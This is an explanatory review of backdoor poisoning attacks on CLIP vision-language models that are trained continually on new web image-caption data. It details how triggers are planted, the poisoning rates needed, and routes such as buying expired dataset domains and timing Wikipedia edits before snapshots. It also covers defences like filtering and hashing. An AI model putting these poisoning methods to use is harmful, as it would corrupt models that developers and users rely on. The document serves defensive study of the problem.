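# Backdoor defence for CLIP models trained continually on new image-caption data

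## CLIP, backdoors and training on new web data

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that OpenAI released in 2021. It maps images and captions to vectors in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" end up close together. It is trained on image-caption pairs from the public web, which nobody checks by hand. An attacker can therefore add a few doctored pairs to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an image carries a chosen mark, called the trigger.

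Models go out of date as the web changes, and retraining from scratch is expensive, so a developer may keep training an existing model on newly collected image-caption pairs. Each update is another chance for poisoned pairs to enter the training data. Most research on this threat assumes that a developer trains one model once, on one dataset, and no published experiment appears to have tested a defence for CLIP on a poisoned stream of new pairs. The evidence comes from backdoor experiments on fixed datasets and from work on continual training, so conclusions about streams are partly inference.

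### How CLIP learns and classifies

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks together. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement describes the training task as picking, from 32,768 randomly sampled captions, the one that accompanied a given image.

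The contrastive loss turns this exercise into a number that training can reduce. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, with images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and captions $t_1,\dots,t_N$. Let $s_{jk}$ be the similarity between the embedding of image $j$ and the embedding of caption $k$. The usual choice is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In a form equivalent to the one that Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, give, the loss is

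$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $j$, among the $N$ captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $j$. The temperature $\tau$, a positive number adjusted during training, sets how much a small difference in similarity changes these probabilities. The loss falls when matching pairs become more similar and when mismatched pairs become less similar.

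A trained CLIP model can sort images into categories without labelled examples, a use known as zero-shot classification. The developer writes one caption per category, and the model picks the caption whose embedding is closest to that of the image. The code repository for OpenAI's *CLIP* includes an example with a diagram of the method as the image and three candidate captions. The model assigns a probability of 99.3% to "a diagram", 0.4% to "a dog" and 0.3% to "a cat".

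Those percentages make a small difference in cosine similarity look large, because the code multiplies each similarity by 100 before converting the scores to probabilities. The output implies that the image's similarity to "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than its similarity to "a dog", so an attacker does not have to move an image's embedding far to change its label.

### How poisoned pairs create a backdoor

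A poisoned pair combines an image containing the trigger with a caption naming the attacker's target. The images are otherwise unrelated, such as a street, a plate of food and a horse, but the captions all name the same thing, such as a banana. Training treats each pair as a true match and pulls the embeddings of its image and caption together. The trigger is the only feature the images share, so the image encoder can reduce the loss on all the pairs by mapping the trigger close to the text embedding of "banana". Afterwards, the encoder also maps new images with the trigger there, whatever else they show.

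Carlini and Terzis (2021) applied this attack to models like CLIP in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. In an ordinary classifier, the label is fixed and only the image side can adapt. CLIP could also reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's, which wouldn't help an attacker who wants images misread. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions for the target. Moving all of those captions is harder than moving the embeddings of the triggered images, so the image encoder learns to associate the trigger with the target.

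They tested the attack on Conceptual Captions, a public set of 3 million web images with captions, and trained 32 models for each setting. Poisoning 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the data, gave the attack a 50% success rate in zero-shot classification. Earlier attacks that left the labels correct had needed to poison about 1% of an ordinary classifier's training data on average. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the backdoor. It was visible in the embeddings, where two random images had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and two images with the trigger had one of 0.78.

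Huang and colleagues later repeated the attack at the same poisoning rate and measured a success rate of 100% with a ResNet-50 image encoder, a standard convolutional network. With a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, they used a poisoning rate of 0.1% and measured a success rate of 99.8%. The success rate evidently depends on the set-up, but in both studies the attack needed far less poison than a person skimming the data would notice.

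For continual training, the number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share of the data. Carlini and Terzis kept the number at 300 while varying the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, and the attack worked about equally well throughout. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the attack remained effective in datasets of up to about a million pairs but weakened in larger ones. These experiments don't show whether 300 poisoned pairs would be enough among the 400 million pairs OpenAI used to train CLIP. They also trained each model on every poisoned pair 30 times, once per pass over the data. Developers often train CLIP models for fewer passes, which should give each poisoned pair less influence.

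It is also unsettled whether classifiers built on a poisoned encoder always inherit its backdoor. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) write in their review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, that they do. But Carlini and Terzis found that a model could be vulnerable in zero-shot use while a simple classifier trained on its embeddings was not, and they had no explanation for the difference.

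### Updating a model without losing what it knows

Continual training replaces the single training run with a cycle. The developer starts from the last checkpoint, the saved model at the end of the previous update, and collects a new batch of pairs. Old pairs may go into the mix as well. Training on this material yields a new checkpoint, which the developer can release and which serves as the starting point next time. If $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for all the weights in the old checkpoint and $D_t$ for the new data, then in the notation of Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, one update is

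$$\theta_t=\mathrm{Train}(\theta_{t-1},D_t)$$

Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TiC-CLIP*, ran this cycle on web data sorted by year.

The familiar difficulty with continual training is forgetting. Ideally, the new weights would keep the loss low on both old and new data. But the developer may no longer have the old data, or may find it too expensive to train on all of it, and minimising the loss on new data alone does nothing to preserve earlier knowledge. *Preserving Cross-Modal Consistency for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) describes the result as new updates overwriting old representations. Forgetting is a greater risk for CLIP than for a model built for one task, because CLIP is valued for zero-shot classification across subjects that no single update covers. *LoRA-Loop* (2025) treats preserving that general ability as an extra requirement for vision-language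 models.

Replay is the most popular remedy, according to *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026). The developer keeps some earlier examples in a memory and minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}+\beta\,L_{\text{memory}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the old material counts. iCaRL, an early method of this type, stores actual images. That costs storage and may conflict with privacy rules. Other methods store only statistical summaries of old embeddings, but those summaries stop fitting once further training moves the image encoder.

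A developer can also do without old data and add a penalty for changing the weights:

$$L_{\text{new}}+\Omega(\theta,\theta_{t-1})$$

The term $\Omega$ grows as the new weights $\theta$ move away from the old ones. In elastic weight consolidation, the best-known example, it grows fastest for the weights that earlier tasks depend on most. Li and colleagues caution that applying a penalty across an entire large pretrained model often limits how well the model can adapt.

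The remaining option is to freeze the existing weights and train small added modules on the new data. The old weights cannot change, but the model grows with each addition and needs a way to select the right module for each input. Garg and colleagues consider this a poor fit for data that changes gradually, with no clear boundaries between tasks.

Li and colleagues use a finer classification with five families, but for security it matters more that every remedy protects what the last checkpoint has learned, which would include any backdoor. Replay has a further weakness, since it could show the model the same poisoned pairs again if its memory was filled from a poisoned batch. Both points are inferences from how the methods work. Most continual-learning studies use image classification and don't include an attacker.

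### What the attacker and the defender can do

Huang and colleagues state the usual threat model for CLIP. The attacker can plant image-caption pairs in the training data, for instance by taking over expired web addresses that a dataset lists, but cannot access the training process. The defender fully controls training but does not know the trigger, the target, the poisoning rate or which pairs are poisoned. This threat model does not cover an attacker who trains a backdoored model and offers it for download.

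When training data arrives in a stream, the same assumptions let the attacker plant poisoned pairs in any update, or in several. The defender in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on pretrained image and text encoders to examine the data. A developer partway through a stream can take such encoders from the last checkpoint, but an earlier update may already have poisoned them.

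### Measuring attacks and defences

Suppose an update contains 10,000 pairs, ten of them poisoned. A detector gives every pair a suspicion score. Nine poisoned pairs score higher than every clean pair, but the tenth scores lower than 999 of the clean ones. The developer trains on all 10,000 pairs anyway, then tests the model on 1,000 images with the trigger and 1,000 without it. The model assigns 600 of the images with the trigger to the attacker's target and correctly classifies 650 of the images without it.

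| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs as a share of all training pairs | 10 / 10,000 = 0.1% |
| AUROC | Chance that the detector scores a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one | 0.99 |
| False positive rate at full recall | Share of clean pairs flagged when the threshold is set to catch every poisoned pair | 999 / 9,990 = 10% |
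| Attack success rate | Share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary images without a trigger | 650 / 1,000 = 65% |

Ten poisoned and 9,990 clean pairs make 99,900 possible comparisons, and the detector gets 999 of them wrong, or 1%, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. Even with that score, catching the last poisoned pair means discarding a tenth of the clean data. If the developer accepts catching nine of the ten, the filter removes no clean data and one poisoned pair gets through. That may be a good trade-off for a single training run, given that Carlini and Terzis needed dozens or hundreds of pairs for their backdoor. It is less clearly a good one for a model that will go through many more updates, each with its own missed poisoned pairs.

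Clean accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a model trained in the same way on clean data, which is the standard Chen and colleagues use. The models that Huang and colleagues trained, for example, reached only about 17% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, but they were trained on 2.3 million pairs, a small fraction of what OpenAI used. Chen and colleagues also judge detection separately from the resulting model, since a detector can rank pairs well and still leave enough poison behind, or remove enough good data, to spoil the next checkpoint.

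### Where a defence can act

Within one update, a defender can intervene on the data, during training or on the finished model. Before training, the defender can score the new pairs, and any pairs kept for replay, and remove suspicious ones before they influence a checkpoint. During training, the defender accepts that some poison will remain and changes the procedure to keep the model from linking the trigger to the target caption, for example by heavily altering the images or adding a loss term. On the finished model, the defender looks for signs of a backdoor, tries to reconstruct the trigger, or retrains the model to remove the association. Huang and colleagues point out that a backdoor still has to be removed after it or its trigger is found.

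These stages depend on one another. To score a dataset, Huang and colleagues first train a CLIP model on the untrusted data and then examine its embeddings, so their filter needs a model that has already been trained on any poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues avoid that step by using an existing pretrained model. In a continual setting, the developer has to choose between the last checkpoint, which is up to date but may be compromised, and an older or separately trained model, which may be safer but has not been trained on the newest subjects on the web.

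## Updating CLIP from dated web crawls: the TiC-CLIP experiments

TiC-CLIP, short for "time-continual" CLIP, provides the most direct evidence on how to update a CLIP model with new web data. Garg and colleagues sorted billions of image-caption pairs by date, trained models on one period after another, and compared the results with retraining from scratch. They did not poison any of the data, so the experiments don't measure what happens to a backdoor, but they do show how much accuracy a model would lose if old data or old weights were discarded.

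### Putting dates on image-caption pairs

The largest of the three datasets, TiC-DataComp, has 12.7 billion pairs from 2014 to 2022. They come from CommonPool, a public collection of pairs found through Common Crawl. Common Crawl is an archive that releases snapshots of the web about once a month. The pairs in CommonPool had no dates, so Garg and colleagues gave each one the date of the earliest snapshot that contained it.

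That date is when Common Crawl first found a pair, which may be some time after its upload. Garg and colleagues looked up the true upload times of 10,000 Flickr images and found that the two dates correlated. The crawl date is accurate enough for studying gradual change, but tracing an attack would require more care. The public release contains only identifiers grouped by year and month, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for TiC-DataComp*, and users must obtain the images separately. If an attacker took over a web address after the snapshot, a newly poisoned image could carry an old date.

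The pairs in the two smaller datasets already had dates. TiC-YFCC contains about 15 million pairs uploaded to Flickr up to 2014, and TiC-RedCaps contains about 12 million posted to Reddit between 2011 and 2020. Garg and colleagues merged the sparse early years and trained on a year or more of data at a time, which gave seven updates for TiC-DataComp and four for each of the two smaller datasets.

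### Testing a model on past and future data

For each period, Garg and colleagues held back some image-caption pairs as a retrieval test. The model has to find the right caption for an image among thousands of candidates, or the right image for a caption, and the score is the share of first choices that are correct. They tested every checkpoint on every period. $E_{ij}$ is the score of the checkpoint from update $i$ on data from period $j$. Scores with $j<i$ show how much the model retains from earlier periods, and scores with $j>i$ show how well it handles data newer than its training data. They also ran 28 standard tests that don't change over time, including ImageNet.

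On the dated retrieval tests for 2021–2022, OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, scored about 8% lower than newer models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project. The two groups looked about equally robust on standard variations of ImageNet. The retrieval gap varied greatly by subject. It was wider for captions mentioning COVID-19 and small for photographs from Flickr.

### Restarting, continuing and replaying

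The standard practice is to train a new model from random weights on all the data collected so far. Garg and colleagues call this the Oracle and let its budget grow with the data. If one ordinary update costs $C$, the Oracle costs $C$ at the first update, $2C$ at the second, and so on. Over $T$ updates the total is

$$C+2C+\dots+TC=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,C$$

A strategy that uses compute $C$ for each update uses $TC$ in total, which is less by a factor of $(T+1)/2$. This factor is 4 for the seven updates of TiC-DataComp and 2.5 for the four updates of the smaller datasets.

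Garg and colleagues compared the Oracle with these cheaper strategies:

- Restart also begins from random weights and uses all the data, but spends only $C$ each time.
- Sequential continues from the last checkpoint and trains on new data alone.
- Patching does the same, then averages the new weights with the old ones.
- Cumulative continues from the last checkpoint and replays old data. The "All" version replays everything. The "Equal" and "Exp" versions replay only as much old data as there is new data. Equal divides it evenly among earlier updates, while Exp takes half from the most recent one and progressively less from those before it.

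The table gives results for TiC-YFCC and the "large" version of TiC-DataComp, which draws on a pool of about a billion image-caption pairs. Scores are percentages. Compute is relative to Sequential, with the TiC-YFCC figure first.

| Strategy | Compute | ImageNet, TiC-YFCC | ImageNet, TiC-DataComp | Retrieval from earlier years, TiC-DataComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 1 / – | 5.2 | – | – |
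| Sequential | 1 / 1 | 17.3 | 44.7 | 52.6 |
| Patching | 1 / 1 | 18.9 | 45.8 | 55.2 |
| Cumulative-Exp | 1 / 1 | 24.1 | 47.3 | 60.4 |
| Cumulative-Equal | 1 / 1 | 23.9 | 47.7 | 60.9 |
| Cumulative-All | 1 / 1 | 29.3 | 48.9 | 62.1 |
| Cumulative-All with extra compute | 1.1 / 1.5 | 29.2 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
| Oracle | 2.5 / 4 | 29.2 | 53.6 | 64.3 |

These scores date from 2023 and are a poor guide to the accuracy of a model trained today, but the differences between strategies are more useful. On TiC-DataComp, Sequential almost matched the Oracle on retrieval from the current year, at 58.4% against 58.6%, but it fell well behind on earlier years and on ImageNet. Replay recovered most of the loss on earlier years, even with a limited amount of old data, but less than half of the loss on ImageNet. With 50% more compute, Cumulative-All came within a point of the Oracle on ImageNet while still using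 2.7 times less compute than the Oracle. At the largest scale, with a pool of about 12 billion pairs, ImageNet accuracy was 66.5% for Sequential, 71.6% for Cumulative-All and 73.3% for the Oracle.

Comparing Restart with Cumulative-All shows how much of a model's ability comes from its earlier training. On TiC-YFCC, the two methods used the same data and the same compute per update, and differed only in their starting weights. Restart reached 5.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 29.3% for Cumulative-All.

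Penalties for forgetting helped much less than replay. On the medium version of TiC-DataComp, one method penalised the new model for changing the similarities that the last checkpoint assigned to images and captions. It scored 19.2% on ImageNet, the same as Sequential, but used more compute. Elastic weight consolidation scored between 17.0% and 18.7%, and stronger penalties gave lower scores.

### What later work adds

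Later studies are more favourable to averaging weights. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) updated models on a sequence built from 63 curated datasets. They found that combining ordinary fine-tuning with weight merging could let models learn new material while retaining old knowledge. *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (2024) used the same benchmark and found that which weights to start from and which to release mattered far more than the merging formula. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey, describes merging as promising but little studied for this kind of training.

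The best amount of replay also depends on the number of updates. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with language models and 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl. Giving every month an equal share of each update left too little room for new text as the months accumulated. Reserving half of each update for new text worked better. Combined with a learning rate that fell over successive updates, this nearly matched the performance of a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less compute.

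Another approach stores no old examples at all. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, add a small trainable layer to each pretrained encoder and alter every update so that it leaves old similarities unchanged. Suppose the columns of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the encoders' outputs for earlier images and captions, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the trainable layers. The similarities between those images and captions are then

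$$Z_1^\top W_1^\top W_2 Z_2$$

If ordinary training would change the product $W_1^\top W_2$ in the direction $\tilde W$, the method subtracts the part that affects old data:

$$\bar W=\tilde W-P_1\tilde W P_2$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are projection matrices that leave the old outputs as they are, so $Z_1^\top P_1=Z_1^\top$ and $P_2Z_2=Z_2$. It follows that

$$Z_1^\top\bar W Z_2=Z_1^\top\tilde W Z_2-Z_1^\top\tilde W Z_2=0$$

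and the old similarities stay the same. In practice the method adjusts each layer separately and the result is approximate, with an error bound proportional to the square of the learning rate.

Liu and colleagues tested their method over 11 updates on seven datasets that included video, sound and depth images as well as text. With the pretrained model LanguageBind, classification accuracy on earlier datasets fell by an average of 15.7 percentage points under ordinary sequential training and 0.1 under their method. But the largest dataset had fewer than 50,000 examples, and none was a dated web crawl. The experiments show that the projection can prevent forgetting in small added layers, a much easier problem than updating all of CLIP on billions of new pairs.

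### Older filters and newer data

Developers usually discard most of a web crawl before training on it. Garg and colleagues compared two filters for this. The basic filter checks only the caption's language and length and the image's size and shape. Bestpool also uses an existing CLIP model to score how well the image and caption match, and favours images that resemble those in ImageNet.

Bestpool kept a larger share of old pairs than of new ones. The basic filter kept nearly equal shares, 24.6% of pairs from 2014–2015 and 24.8% of those from 2021–2022 by Garg and colleagues' counts. The paper links Bestpool's bias to filtering with off-the-shelf CLIP models, but in their conference slides Garg and colleagues attribute it to the use of ImageNet. The two filters differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show how much of the bias is due to the age of the CLIP model.

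*Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of CLIP filtering, gives another reason to suspect the CLIP model itself. It suggests that the filter may favour data resembling OpenAI's training data for CLIP. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this because the company has not released that data.

The effect on the finished model is less clear than the bias in selection. Garg and colleagues report that models trained on Bestpool data did about 6% better on the standard tests but more than 5% worse on dated retrieval. However, in their table for continually trained models, Bestpool also leads on retrieval, scoring 68.5% on current-year data against 55.5% for Cumulative-All.

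The selection bias could also affect any backdoor defence that uses an older model to judge new pairs. Such a defence treats a poor match between image and caption as suspicious, but a correctly captioned photograph of something that became common after the model's training may also score poorly because the model has not learned the subject. A strict threshold would then remove the new material that the update was supposed to add, and loosening it would let more poison through. Nobody has measured this effect on a poisoned stream, but the poor results of OpenAI's models on COVID-19 captions make it plausible.

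A newer judge would not necessarily solve the problem. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on images of 560 unusual or recent concepts. Models released in 2021, all versions of OpenAI's CLIP, recognised 61.6% of the images on average. The average was only 62.9% for models from 2023 and rose to 72.5% for those from 2025. On culturally specific concepts, however, the 2025 models did 11.6 percentage points worse than the 2021 models. Luo and colleagues used one of OpenAI's models to select the images, which may have affected that model's scores, and the groups also differ in model size and training data. A developer would need to test a judge on the subjects in the new crawl instead of relying on its release date.

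A realistic test of a backdoor defence on a dated stream would use only models that existed when each batch arrived, so that later data could not influence the results. Similarly, the TiC-LM experiments left out a standard quality filter because its training data came from all the months in the dataset.

### What the strategies imply for security

Old weights and replayed pairs could each carry a backdoor into a new checkpoint. The table below shows which of the two each strategy keeps. The conclusions about backdoors are inferences from the training procedures.

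| Strategy | Old weights | Old pairs used at the seventh update |
|---|---|---|
| Restart and Oracle | Discarded | All |
| Sequential | Inherited | None |
| Patching | Inherited, then averaged in again | None |
| Cumulative-Exp | Inherited | Mostly recent, with 1/32 of the replayed data from the first update |
| Cumulative-Equal | Inherited | An equal share from each earlier update |
| Cumulative-All | Inherited | All |

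None of these strategies discards both the old weights and the old data. Restart and the Oracle discard the old weights but train on every poisoned pair still in the archive, which could create the backdoor again. Sequential training never reuses old poisoned pairs, but it starts from weights that may already contain the backdoor. Cumulative training, the most accurate option on a limited compute budget, carries both risks, and the number of poisoned pairs it replays depends on how the developer samples old data.

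A backdoor may not survive an update, even though the model inherits the earlier weights. In TiC-CLIP, each update worked best when the learning rate returned to its original maximum. On the medium dataset, lowering that maximum to a fifth of its value reduced ImageNet accuracy from 24.0% to 16.3%. Updates at the original maximum can change the weights a great deal, and might weaken a backdoor along with other things the model has learned. Methods that deliberately preserve old behaviour are more worrying. If the earlier data included poisoned pairs, Liu and colleagues' projection would protect the similarity between the trigger and the target caption just as it protects the similarities learned from clean pairs.

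Garg and colleagues tried using the latest checkpoint to select old pairs for replay, choosing those whose images and captions matched especially well or especially badly. Neither method changed ImageNet accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points compared with random selection, and scoring the pairs took extra compute. Keeping the best matches could also be dangerous, because a backdoored model would score a triggered image and its target caption as a good match. Random selection avoids that problem with almost no loss of accuracy.

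Restarting from clean data is practical occasionally, provided the developer can clean the data first. Retraining at the seventh update with the Oracle's compute budget takes $7C$, as much as all seven ordinary updates together. Doing this once doubles the total compute, while retraining at every update quadruples it. Restarting with only an ordinary update's compute budget would probably produce a much weaker model, as the 5.2% score on TiC-YFCC suggests.

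A developer who has kept older checkpoints may need less compute if they go back to one from before the attack. For example, if poison first entered at the fifth of seven updates, the developer could return to the fourth checkpoint, remove the poisoned pairs and repeat the last three updates, using $3C$ of compute. This only works if the developer can tell when the first poisoned pairs arrived and which pairs are poisoned.

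## How poisoned pairs enter a web stream and add up

Most large image-caption datasets are lists of links, which makes it hard to tell when poison arrived. The maintainer publishes a caption and a web address for each image, but not the image itself, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Developers download the images later, sometimes after years, and get whatever the address returns that day.

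In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of ten web-scale datasets an attacker could take over. They did not poison any of the datasets.

### Expired domains and dead links

When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy it and decide what every address under it returns. The dataset's captions stay as its maintainer recorded them, so the new owner controls only the images.

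In 2022, expired domains accounted for 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pairs, and 1.04% of those in Conceptual Captions. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, far more than the 300 pairs Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor.

Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new lists are not safe either. COYO-700M, another large list, took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

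Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains from each, returning an error to every image request and logging the traffic. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

An attacker who can't change the captions can look for domains whose captions already mention the target. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target labels, they took 1,000 images with suitable captions and replaced them with one unrelated picture. A CLIP model trained for 32 passes over this data gave that picture the wrong label in six of the ten cases. This shows that 1,000 pairs among 400 million can affect what CLIP learns, but not how well a backdoor would work at that scale, because the attack uses no trigger and makes the model misread only one particular image.

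By August 2022, about 183 million LAION-400M images differed at least slightly from the originals, so a real attack of this kind would be hard to spot among the ordinary changes. Carlini and colleagues checked a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious.

Dead links also change a dataset without any attacker. Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2.3 million of the original 3.3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions because many addresses no longer worked. Some addresses returned a notice that the image was no longer available, and this notice entered the dataset with the old caption. Two developers who download the same list a year apart will therefore train on different data.

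Huang and colleagues also found what looks like an accidental backdoor. Conceptual Captions contains 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes, all with the same caption. They reconstructed a cake-like pattern from their own model, and it worked as a trigger on 92% of test images. A pattern they reconstructed from a public OpenCLIP model, trained on a larger dataset from the same family, worked on 99%. Ordinary repetition on the web can apparently create the kind of association in CLIP that an attacker would plant.

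### Edits timed before a snapshot

Other sources distribute copies of their content instead of links. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month. Moderators revert most vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot process copies an article before they fix it, the snapshot keeps the vandalised version permanently.

Carlini and colleagues could usually predict from public edit records when the snapshot process would reach a Wikipedia article, to within about 30 minutes. They combined this with data on how quickly moderators act and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. They made no edits to test this and acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably reduce the figure. Wikipedia matters more for language models than for CLIP, although some image-caption datasets include many images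 from its articles. Carlini and colleagues also suggest that Common Crawl may have a similar weakness.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest protection against replaced images is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file changes. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, released hashes.

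Strict checking rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing, because these also alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose about 60% of the images still available. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original image's perceptual hash.

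The remedy for snapshots is to make their timing less useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues calculate that visiting Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them from a randomly timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply moderators' corrections before releasing it. Allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both measures assume that moderators can recognise a malicious edit.

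These safeguards protect newly collected pairs less well. A hash can prove that an image has not changed since it was first downloaded, but not that it was clean when it was downloaded. Common Crawl has no trusted earlier copy and no moderators to correct it. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a pair only if it appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites. In continual training, this rule could also remove new subjects that only a few sites have covered.

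Hashes are more useful for replay. A developer who stores only links and downloads old images again for each update gives an attacker a new chance to replace them each time. The developer can avoid this by storing the images, or by recording a hash at the first download and checking later downloads against it.

### Five updates with an imperfect filter

Suppose a developer archives the pairs from every update. Each update brings 3 million new pairs, 300 of them poisoned with the same trigger and target. A filter removes 95% of the poisoned pairs and almost no clean ones. These numbers are invented for illustration.

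Fifteen poisoned pairs survive each update, so the archive contains 75 after five updates. By then the archive has grown to 15 million pairs, so a developer who tracked only the poisoning rate would see the same 0.0005% as after the first update.

How often the model trains on those pairs depends on replay. If $p$ poisoned pairs arrive with each update and the filter catches a fraction $r$ of them, the archive holds $Tp(1-r)$ poisoned pairs after $T$ updates. Training on the whole archive once per update uses poisoned pairs this many times in total:

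$$p(1-r)\,(1+2+\dots+T)=p(1-r)\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

| Update | Poisoned pairs in the archive | Total uses without replay | Total uses with full replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 150 |
| 5 | 75 | 75 | 225 |

Full replay triples the model's exposure to poison in this example, but it also triples the amount of training. The main comparisons by Garg and colleagues instead gave each update a fixed compute budget. If the developer can train on only 3 million pairs per update and draws them at random from the whole archive, each update uses about 15 poisoned pairs, and the total after five updates is about 75, the same as without replay. However, the exposure is weighted towards the oldest poison. On average, the model trains 2.3 times on each poisoned pair from the first update and only 0.2 times on each one from the fifth.

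To hold the archive to 75 poisoned pairs over 20 updates instead of five, the filter would have to catch 98.75% of poisoned pairs.

### Does the number or the share matter?

The danger from those 75 pairs depends partly on whether a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned pairs or a certain share of the data. If it needs a certain number, the risk grows with each update, but if it needs a certain share, the stream in the example is no more dangerous after five updates than after one.

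The strongest evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, rather than their share of the data, comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

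Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered most. The same was true when they fine-tuned a single model on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. These tests are relevant to CLIP because they vary the amount of clean data without changing the model's size. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have offset their extra clean data when comparing models of different sizes. A CLIP model in a stream would have no such offset, because it usually stays the same size while its archive grows.

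Comparable experiments on CLIP have used only fixed datasets. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about repairing poisoned models, varied both the number of poisoned pairs and the size of the dataset. The table shows its results alongside the main backdoor result from Carlini and Terzis.

| Study | Poisoned pairs | All pairs | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
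| Bansal and colleagues | 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 95.3% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 98.1% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 99.9% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,500 | 1.5 million | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,500 | 500,000 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 50% |

With 1,500 poisoned pairs, a sixfold change in the poisoning rate made almost no difference to the attack's success. But the attack already succeeded nearly 100% of the time, so any effect would have been hard to see. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor that Carlini and Terzis tested was weaker in larger datasets. They measured its strength by how similar the embeddings of triggered images were, averaged over eight models per setting, because measuring attack success reliably would have taken too much compute.

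Their attacks on single images also suggest that success doesn't depend only on the number of poisoned pairs. Attacks using three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions succeeded 40% of the time, while attacks using 15 among 15 million Flickr images, the same share, succeeded 20% of the time. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that extra clean data dilutes an attack.

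Together, the CLIP results suggest that once there are enough poisoned pairs, their number matters more than their share of the data, though diluting them with clean pairs still matters when their number is near the minimum needed for the attack. A plausible reason why number matters more is that clean images almost never contain the trigger. Adding more of them therefore does little directly to make the model unlearn the link between the trigger and the target, although the extra training may weaken that link indirectly.

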